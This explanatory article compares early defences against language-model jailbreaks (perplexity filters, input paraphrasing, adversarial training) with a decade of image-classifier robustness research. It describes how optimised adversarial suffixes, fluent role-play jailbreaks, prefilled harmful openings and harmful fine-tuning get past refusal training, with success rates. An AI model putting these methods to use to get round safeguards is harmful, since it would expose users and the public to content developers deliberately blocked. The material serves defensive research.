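# Baseline defences against jailbreaks of language models, compared with adversarial robustness in computer vision

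## What jailbreak attacks are and how defences against them are judged

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People wrote the first ones by hand and shared them on social media after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically by searching for a string to add to the request. These automated attacks resembled a problem in computer vision, where researchers had known for about ten years that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) give the wrong answer. They had tried three broad kinds of defence: detecting the altered images, cleaning them, and training the classifier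 on them.

A few weeks later, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) applied simple versions of all three defences to language models. Detection and cleaning, which had a poor record on images, did surprisingly well on text. Training on attacks, the strongest defence for images, did almost nothing in the reduced form that the available compute allowed. It was unclear how much of the contrast was due to a real difference between text and images, and how much to the weakness of the attacks available in 2023.

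### Tokens and refusal training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a reply, the system picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

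Each factor depends on everything before it, so the first few tokens of a reply strongly influence the rest. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Language models first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, and after this stage they have no strong tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train them further on example conversations written by people and on judgements about which of several replies is better. This second stage trains them to refuse some requests, among other things.

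In the models of 2023, the first few words of a reply could account for most of the apparent safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and found that it began its reply with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. A version of the model without refusal training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when they forced its replies to begin with the most effective refusal phrase. When they instead started the refusal-trained models partway into a harmful answer, the chance that the models would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer.

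They attribute this to the training data. People writing example conversations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens by refusing never gets far enough into a harmful answer for training to penalise it there. Newer methods extend the effect of safety training further into the reply. *Staged-Competence*, the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Models trained this way also resisted attacks better when the attacker supplied the opening words.

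*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) had already proposed two more general explanations for why jailbreaks work. One is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The other is that refusal training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the original training on text, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023. These included all 32 prompts taken from the developers' own red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults before others do. Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would not solve the problem.

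### Optimised suffixes and fluent jailbreaks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the definition of a successful jailbreak formally. The attacker starts from a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model $M$ would refuse, and applies some transformation $\mathcal{T}$ to it. The attack succeeds if

$$\text{Judge}\big(M(\mathcal{T}(P_{\text{harm}})),\; P_{\text{harm}}\big) = \text{true}$$

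where the judge is a person or another model that decides whether the reply fulfils the request. The judge compares the reply with the original request and never sees the disguised one. A model that obligingly answers some watered-down version of the question has not been broken.

The kind of transformation an attacker uses matters a lot to a defender. The attack of Zou and colleagues adds an adversarial suffix to an unchanged request. An automated search adjusts a string of about 20 tokens until the model is unlikely to refuse. The search uses gradients, which are derivatives that indicate how changes to the input would alter the model's output. It also uses trial and error, because text changes in whole tokens and gradients only roughly predict the effect of such large changes. The resulting string is usually gibberish to people.

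One suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial systems whose internals the attackers could not see. At least one of several suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the results explain why suffix attacks became the standard test for the first defences.

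A fluent jailbreak is written in ordinary language. It may rely on role play, persuasion or a conversation that drifts over several turns, and it contains no odd string for a filter to detect or a cleaning step to remove. Most known attacks are closer to this kind. Of the 34 that Xu and colleagues list, 23 work through the wording of the whole prompt rather than individual tokens, and most need only an ordinary user's access. An attacker can also combine the two kinds. When the suffix failed against GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors reworded the requests by hand, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and got nearly all of them through.

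A defence can work very well against suffixes and still leave a model easy to jailbreak with other attacks. Current models refuse almost every undisguised harmful request, but this is weak evidence that they will refuse disguised ones. *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models* (2026), a small study, tested seven models, including GPT-5, with questions on eight forbidden themes in medical ethics. The models gave harmful answers close to 0% of the time when asked directly and 82.1% of the time when a jailbreak was used.

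Broader assessments are a little more encouraging about the trend. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* covers universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most forbidden requests in a domain and can help a user complete a long harmful process. Every system tested had one, but for some models the time needed to find it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have 10 attempts. That figure appears beside results on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, so it may not describe jailbreaks alone.

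### The counterpart in images

The image attack is easier to define. Write an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a list of small changes $\eta$ and shows the classifier

$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i| \le \epsilon$$

$\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the max norm, the largest change to any single number in the list. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. In their example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a change of that size is invisible to a person but makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

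Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. The bound $\epsilon$ stays fixed while $n$ grows with the size of the image, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the total. A typical image classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers.

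The bound keeps the problem meaningful. Without it, an attacker could swap the cat for a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The bound also gives defenders a definite target, since a classifier is robust on an image if no change within the bound alters its answer. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent, because the prompt doesn't need to look innocent. An image attack also aims to make the classifier make a mistake, whereas a jailbreak aims to get the model to do something it can do but normally refuses to do.

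### Three families of defence, and what the attacker knows

Detection blocks or flags inputs that look like attacks. The simplest detector for language models measures perplexity, roughly how improbable the text is according to a model, because gibberish suffixes should stand out. Input preprocessing changes every input before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the attack while leaving the request intact. For example, a second model can paraphrase the prompt.

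Adversarial training changes the model itself, by training it on attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula for images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible. In practice, the trainer finds new attacks against the current model at every step, which is feasible only if finding them takes little computation.

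These families came from work on image classifiers, and they leave out some places where a chatbot developer can intervene. Xu and colleagues also list standing safety instructions before the user's prompt, monitoring while the model writes, and filters on the finished answer. Developers now tend to combine several such layers, a strategy the International AI Safety Report calls defence-in-depth.

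How well an attack or defence works depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can only send queries and read the responses. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know a model's design but not its parameters. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against a particular defence. NIST treats it as part of the white-box case because the attacker has to know the defence.

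Research on images took white-box security as its standard, but Jain and colleagues argue that for language models it should be only an aspiration, and that grey-box security is the sensible goal. They reason that companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, and that anyone who has a model's parameters doesn't need a clever prompt because they can train the refusals away. Qi and colleagues provide strong evidence for the second point. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

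The first point seems weaker. The suffixes of Zou and colleagues transferred to GPT-3.5 even though its parameters are secret, and an attacker can often guess the design of a defence without seeing its parameters. White-box tests are also useful even when no real attacker has that much access, because they show how a defence performs in the worst case.

### The numbers a defence needs

The first measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as obtaining the forbidden answer. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Under that assumption, a defence that stops 93% of single attempts would fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times.

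The second measure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defence wrongly flags or blocks. Even a low rate matters because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its filter catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the other requests. Of the 10,990 requests it flags, 9,990, or about 91%, will be harmless.

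The third is the loss of usefulness, which is how much worse the answers get when the defence lets a request through. The first number is trivial to perfect if the other two are ignored, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such a model safe but useless.

Recent work usually reports all three in some form. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack success and the share of prompts the model does not refuse, out of 1,050 drawn from general instructions and a test for excessive caution. It also reports accuracy on six standard question sets and a score for longer conversations. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also counts the extra tokens read and written when a defence is used, and finds that some defences that ask a model to check for harm refuse a large share of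 legitimate requests.

### The 2023 test bed

Jain and colleagues asked which threat models (assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) are useful in practice for language models, how baseline defences perform under those models, and how securing a language model differs from securing an image classifier. They deliberately tested plain versions of the defences and were not trying to invent a good one.

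They used open models of about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of 500 instructions on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and dangerous advice. For the attack, they optimised the 20-token suffix on two models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried it on others as well. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of 29 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This rule is crude because it counts a harmless, rambling reply as a success.

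AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, was used to measure usefulness. A stronger model compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons won. Without a defence, Vicuna scored 54.41% and Guanaco 53.23%, so the drop from these scores shows how much usefulness is lost when a defence is added. The same harmless instructions were used to count the filter's false positives.

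They limited the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change, because attacks on text take far more computation than attacks on images. The attack string could be any length, but the search for it could use no more than 513,000 model evaluations across the two models. That is the budget of the original attack, in which 500 rounds of 512 candidate strings on two models account for 512,000 evaluations.

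One more set of figures is needed to read the results, namely how often each model gave in with no suffix at all.

| Model | Success rate, request alone | Success rate, with suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 78% | 70% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% |

Falcon and Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without the adversarial suffix, so they show almost nothing about how well a defence restores refusals. Vicuna is the most informative model for this purpose, and Guanaco is noticeably less so. Even for Vicuna, a defence that only removes the suffix can at best be expected to return the model to its behaviour without the suffix, shown in the first column.

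## What image classifiers taught about detection, input cleaning and adversarial training

By 2023, when Jain and colleagues tried their three baseline defences on language models, researchers had been testing the same ideas on images for most of a decade. Almost every detector and cleaning method had failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Adversarial training had held up better, but only partly, and it required a great deal of computation. Even on a simple dataset of small images, the best classifier mislabelled nearly three in ten attacked images.

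Three public image collections recur in this work. MNIST holds 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and horses. ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to $\epsilon$. A higher score is better for the defender, unlike a higher attack success rate. The usual $\epsilon$ for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

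### Detecting altered images

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and got past all of them, even though detecting an adversarial image looks easier than classifying it correctly. A detector only has to flag the image as suspicious, without working out what it shows.

Their attack starts from a picture $x$ and searches for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

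$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two pictures (the sum of the squared changes), which keeps the alteration small. The term $\ell$ falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong label the attacker chose, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. To get past a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner rewrote $\ell$ so that it also stays high while the detector flags the picture. A single gradient search can then target both the classifier and the detector.

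Grosse and colleagues retrained a classifier with an extra category for altered images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by people unaware of that category. When Carlini and Wagner designed their attack for the retrained classifier, they succeeded every time, and the alterations had to grow by only 10% on average. Hiding the classifier's parameters barely helped, because when they trained a copy on a separate half of the data and attacked that, 98% of the resulting images also fooled the original. On CIFAR-10, the method performed poorly even against unaware attackers, since it had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of attacks.

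The detector most like a perplexity filter came from Feinman and colleagues. It flags an image if the network's internal representation of it is unlike those of training images with the same label, on the theory that an attack makes the representation less typical. The theory failed on CIFAR-10, where the altered image scored as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. The detector did better on MNIST, where an attacker who knew about it could still evade it but had to make changes large enough for people to begin to notice.

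Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a statistical difference between clean and attacked images that turned out to be specific to MNIST. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank frame, so pixels near the edge are nearly always zero, and attacks changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no blank frame.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose label kept changing. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed. The detector still caught 60% of the attacks, and a tester who stopped there would have reported a working defence. They found that their search had stalled because of the scale of the detector's score. They then searched for images that would get the wrong label from many versions of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off, and this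 succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the necessary change to the image was about five times larger than without the detector, but still invisible.

Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images. Six performed much worse than their papers reported even when the attacker only used a stronger standard attack and made no effort to avoid detection.

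### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a reason to doubt that detection is an easy alternative to robust classification, and it applies beyond these ten designs. He proved that a detector robust to perturbations of a given size can be used to build a classifier robust to perturbations half that size.

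A detector $f$ outputs either a label or a rejection for each image. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either outputs $y$ or rejects the image. The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything.

Now suppose an attacker supplies an image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the original $x$. The new classifier, which must always give a label, works as follows:

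1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return the label of that image.

A label from step 1 must be correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and in that region $f$ never gives a wrong label. The search in step 2 always finds something, because the original $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

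$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ also lies in the region where $f$ makes no mistakes, and its label is $y$. The argument has a close relative in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is impractical to run because step 2 searches an enormous space of images, but it uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does, and that nobody knows how to use slow computation to make them more robust. If he is right, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should surprise us as much as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier he could find at 4/255, trained without outside data,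 reached about 79%.

He then worked out what 14 published detectors implied. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added up the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and counted everything else as success. This can only understate a paper's claim. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known. One CIFAR-10 detector implied 75% robust accuracy at a perturbation distance where the best classifier reached 30%. If the published results were right, simple statistical tests had produced a breakthrough in robust classification that none of the papers mentioned.

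Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and then generalised their results to all attacks. One paper that tried adaptive attacks on MNIST allowed changes larger than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large can turn one digit into another, so the detector could only have scored well because the attack was weak.

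The comparison classifiers in this check date from 2019 to 2021, so later progress may have closed the few small gaps (43% against 36% in one case), but most gaps were far too wide for that. Passing the check also doesn't show that a detector works. The two detectors that passed, by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues, did so because their reported accuracy was modest.

Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within a given limit can succeed, give some support to the factor of two between the limits for detection and classification. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, which implies that a detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255 is possible. The best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

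The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that even some image attacks, such as sticking a conspicuous patch onto the picture, lack such a measure. Jailbreaks lack one too, so we cannot use the theorem to judge whether a prompt filter is plausible.

### Cleaning the input, and gradients that lead nowhere

The system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ is the classifier. The cleaning step might compress, blur or redraw the image, but it changes ordinary images very little, so $g(x) \approx x$.

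Many of these steps interfere with gradient attacks for a reason that has little to do with cleaning. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded values the same. The gradient is then zero and gives the attacker no direction to search in. The attack fails and the defence looks robust, even though many images that fool the classifier may exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found ways around three versions of it.

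When a step like rounding destroys the gradient, the attacker can run the cleaning step normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the approximation usually gives roughly the right direction for changing the image. If the defence makes random choices, one gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients from many draws. If the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, the gradient can vanish or explode. The attacker can then approximate the chain or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid it.

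Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly, within the limits that the original authors had set. Some of the drops were extreme:

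| Defence | Images | Robust accuracy in the original paper | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same recoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
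| Moving the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging over a sample of them was enough to break the defence. The two papers whose results survived both used adversarial training.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. Each is something that shouldn't happen if the attacker's search is working:

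- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds successful changes where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might miss cases, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet categories at 4/255, the noise raised robust accuracy against a standard attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the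 noise.

Some forms of cleaning seem to help a little. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked image compression on ImageNet with methods adapted to each compressor. With perturbations of up to 8/255, an otherwise ordinary classifier had 0.24% accuracy behind JPEG and about 21% behind two learned compressors that fill in realistic detail. With the realism turned down, the same two compressors gave 9% and 12%. Räber and colleagues looked for obfuscated gradients and concluded that these did not explain the difference. But their attacks took only 10 steps by default, so 21% may be too high.

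### How diffusion purification lost its lead

The most promising cleaning method of recent years was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, intended to mask the attacker's changes, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 71.29%, about as good as the best adversarial training.

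The defence is also hard to attack, because it makes fresh random choices every time and computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Early tests therefore used approximate gradients. In 2023, Lee and Kim reduced robust accuracy to 51.13% with a more careful attack. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then computed the full gradient, saving memory by recomputing intermediate results. Their attack took 200 steps, averaged 20 random draws at each step, and reduced robust accuracy to 45.83%.

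Li and colleagues doubled the number of steps, and separately the number of draws, but neither change lowered DiffPure's accuracy further, which suggests that the attack had reached its limit. They tested on only 512 images, but repeated the test three times, and the results varied by about one percentage point. A simpler attack that ignores the cleaning step had broken earlier defences, but it left DiffPure with 81.40% accuracy. Relying on it as the standard adaptive attack would have overestimated DiffPure's accuracy under attack by 35 percentage points.

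DiffPure still provides some robustness. But its 45.83% is slightly below what Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 for the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, and far below what adversarial training achieved by the time DiffPure was published.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined why DiffPure had seemed so strong. They found that it left an attacked image, on average, more than three times as far from the original as the attack had put it, rather than moving it back towards the original. Most of the movement came from the defence's random choices. These also mislead the attacker, because the best change for one random draw has little in common with the best change for another. Averaging over draws only partly solves this problem for the attacker.

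When Liu and Wei gave the attacker the exact random draw that the defence would use, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They treat 23.7% as the real robustness and the rest as gradient masking. That seems a little harsh, since a real attacker would not normally know the draw, and unpredictability does make a single attempt less likely to succeed. But it gives weaker protection against an attacker who can submit the same image many times and needs to succeed only once.

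Keeping the choice of cleaning method secret may not help much either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks against one diffusion-based cleaner and used them unchanged on eight other cleaning methods, including filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion models. With each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker had full access to the classifier behind the cleaners, which makes the task easier, but could not inspect or query the cleaner under attack.

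### Adversarial training

The inner problem in Mądry and colleagues' min-max objective is to find the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit, and nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. In practice the trainer starts from a small random change and improves it step by step:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{t-1}, y)\big)\Big)$$

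For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}$ then pulls back any value that has moved beyond the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, although here it is used to increase the loss.

A typical recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten such steps with $\alpha = 2/255$. The outer problem is then ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked images, paired with their correct labels. Because of the repeated search for attacks, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

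Two of the ICLR papers show what happens when the inner attack is weak or stale. One method saved computation by taking some of its attacks from a model trained earlier and making the rest in a single step. At a limit of 0.015, it kept about 15% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70%. The other method, in the second row of the table above, recoded its images and trained on attacks found by a search that worked poorly on recoded images. The resulting classifier resisted that search 80% of the time but a better attack only 30% of the time, compared with the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without recoding.

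That 47%, on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), is a good starting point for the history of the method. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, made later claims easier to compare. It restricts which kinds of model may enter and tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Developers could learn to resist just those four, so the organisers also accept results from outsiders who have designed an adaptive attack on an entry.

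Progress has been steady but slow. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website with an older copy of what appears to be the leaderboard, gives 59.53% for a 2019 method that added unlabelled images to the training data. By 2023 the best figure was about 71%, largely because of bigger networks and tens of millions of synthetic training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%. Its classifier labelled 93.68% of unattacked images correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all of them right, so robustness still lowers accuracy on unattacked images by several points.

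### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would finish the job. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from these quantities. For perfect synthetic images, two of their formulas take the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

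Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the results, and this $\alpha$ is not the step size above. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ stays fixed and corresponds to robust accuracy of about 90%.

Progress toward that ceiling is also very slow. They estimate that reaching human performance on pictures 32 pixels wide would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Better training methods could change the estimate, since the formulas describe only the networks and methods used to derive them.

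To find out why there should be a ceiling, they examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. Assuming people would get all the other images right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The remaining tenth or so consists of human mistakes, but the attack doesn't explain all of them, because the three team members also mislabelled some of the tiny pictures in their unattacked form. Their accuracy on those was 25 percentage points higher. A stricter rule counted an image as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. Under that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) no longer fitted their labels. Some had become too murky to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and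 the classifier mistook the altered image for the same wrong object.

The sample of people was tiny and far from neutral, and the close match with the formula may be partly luck. The basic finding is still persuasive, because anyone can look at the images. A limit of 8/255 was supposed to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, but for some images the answer changes. Excluding these invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a large gap remains even on a fairer test.

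### What carried over to language models

The clearest lesson is that a detector's success against attackers who don't know it exists is very weak evidence of its success against attackers who do. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a detector to attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and to report how many attacks it catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both recommendations apply directly to prompt filters, and testing language-model defences with such adaptive attacks later became a research topic of its own.

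A failed attack is also weak evidence that a defence works when the attacker's search may have stalled. This is a bigger worry with text than with images, because gradients are a poorer guide, and the suffix searches used against language models in 2023 were known to be crude. Warning signs known from image classifiers can help to distinguish a strong defence from a bad search. For instance, if suffixes found on another model work better against the defended model than suffixes found on the defended model itself, that suggests the search is bad.

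Jain and colleagues' 2023 tests capped the number of model evaluations an attacker could use, which conflicts with advice from image research. Athalye and colleagues wrote that artificial limits on an attacker's computation are not meaningful, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. The cap is reasonable for judging which attacks were practical at the time, but some of the protection measured under it could disappear as computation gets cheaper or someone finds a faster search method.

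Compute matters even more for adversarial training, because the image results suggest that the attacks used in training must be strong and generated anew as the model changes. About ten gradient steps per batch are enough for images, whereas the original suffix search against language models took 512,000 model evaluations. The lessons from images transfer only in part, but this difference in compute alone made the full method impractical for language models in 2023.

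## Filtering prompts by perplexity

A perplexity filter flags any prompt to which a language model assigns too low a probability, on the assumption that people write fairly predictable text and optimisers produce less predictable text. In the 2023 tests, it caught practically every ordinary suffix attack, and its better version also caught most attacks tuned to avoid it. But it flagged far too many harmless prompts for a service to refuse every flagged prompt, and it misses jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

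### Averages, thresholds and windows

The filter scores each token by the negative logarithm of its probability given the tokens before it, in units called nats if the logarithm is the natural one. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, and a token with a probability of 1 in 8,100 scores 9. The filter averages these scores over the $n$ tokens of the prompt $x$:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

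The perplexity is the exponential of this average. Dividing by $n$ is essential because the sum grows with every token, so a long, normal letter would otherwise score higher than a short string of nonsense. In the version Jain and colleagues tested, a prompt passes if its log perplexity is below a threshold $T$.

Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a high-perplexity suffix. Suppose a hypothetical prompt has 40 tokens of ordinary request at 3 nats each, followed by a 10-token suffix at 9 nats each. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20, and the suffix alone about 8,100. The average over the whole prompt is $(40 \times 3 + 10 \times 9)/50 = 4.2$ nats, a perplexity of about 67, which is common among harmless prompts.

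The windowed filter avoids this problem by splitting the prompt into consecutive chunks and flagging the prompt if any chunk's perplexity exceeds the threshold. Jain and colleagues used chunks of 10 tokens. In the example, the four request chunks each score 20 and the suffix chunk scores 8,100, so almost any threshold would separate them. The gap is smaller if the suffix straddles two chunks. A chunk with five request tokens and five suffix tokens averages 6 nats per token, which is a perplexity of about 400.

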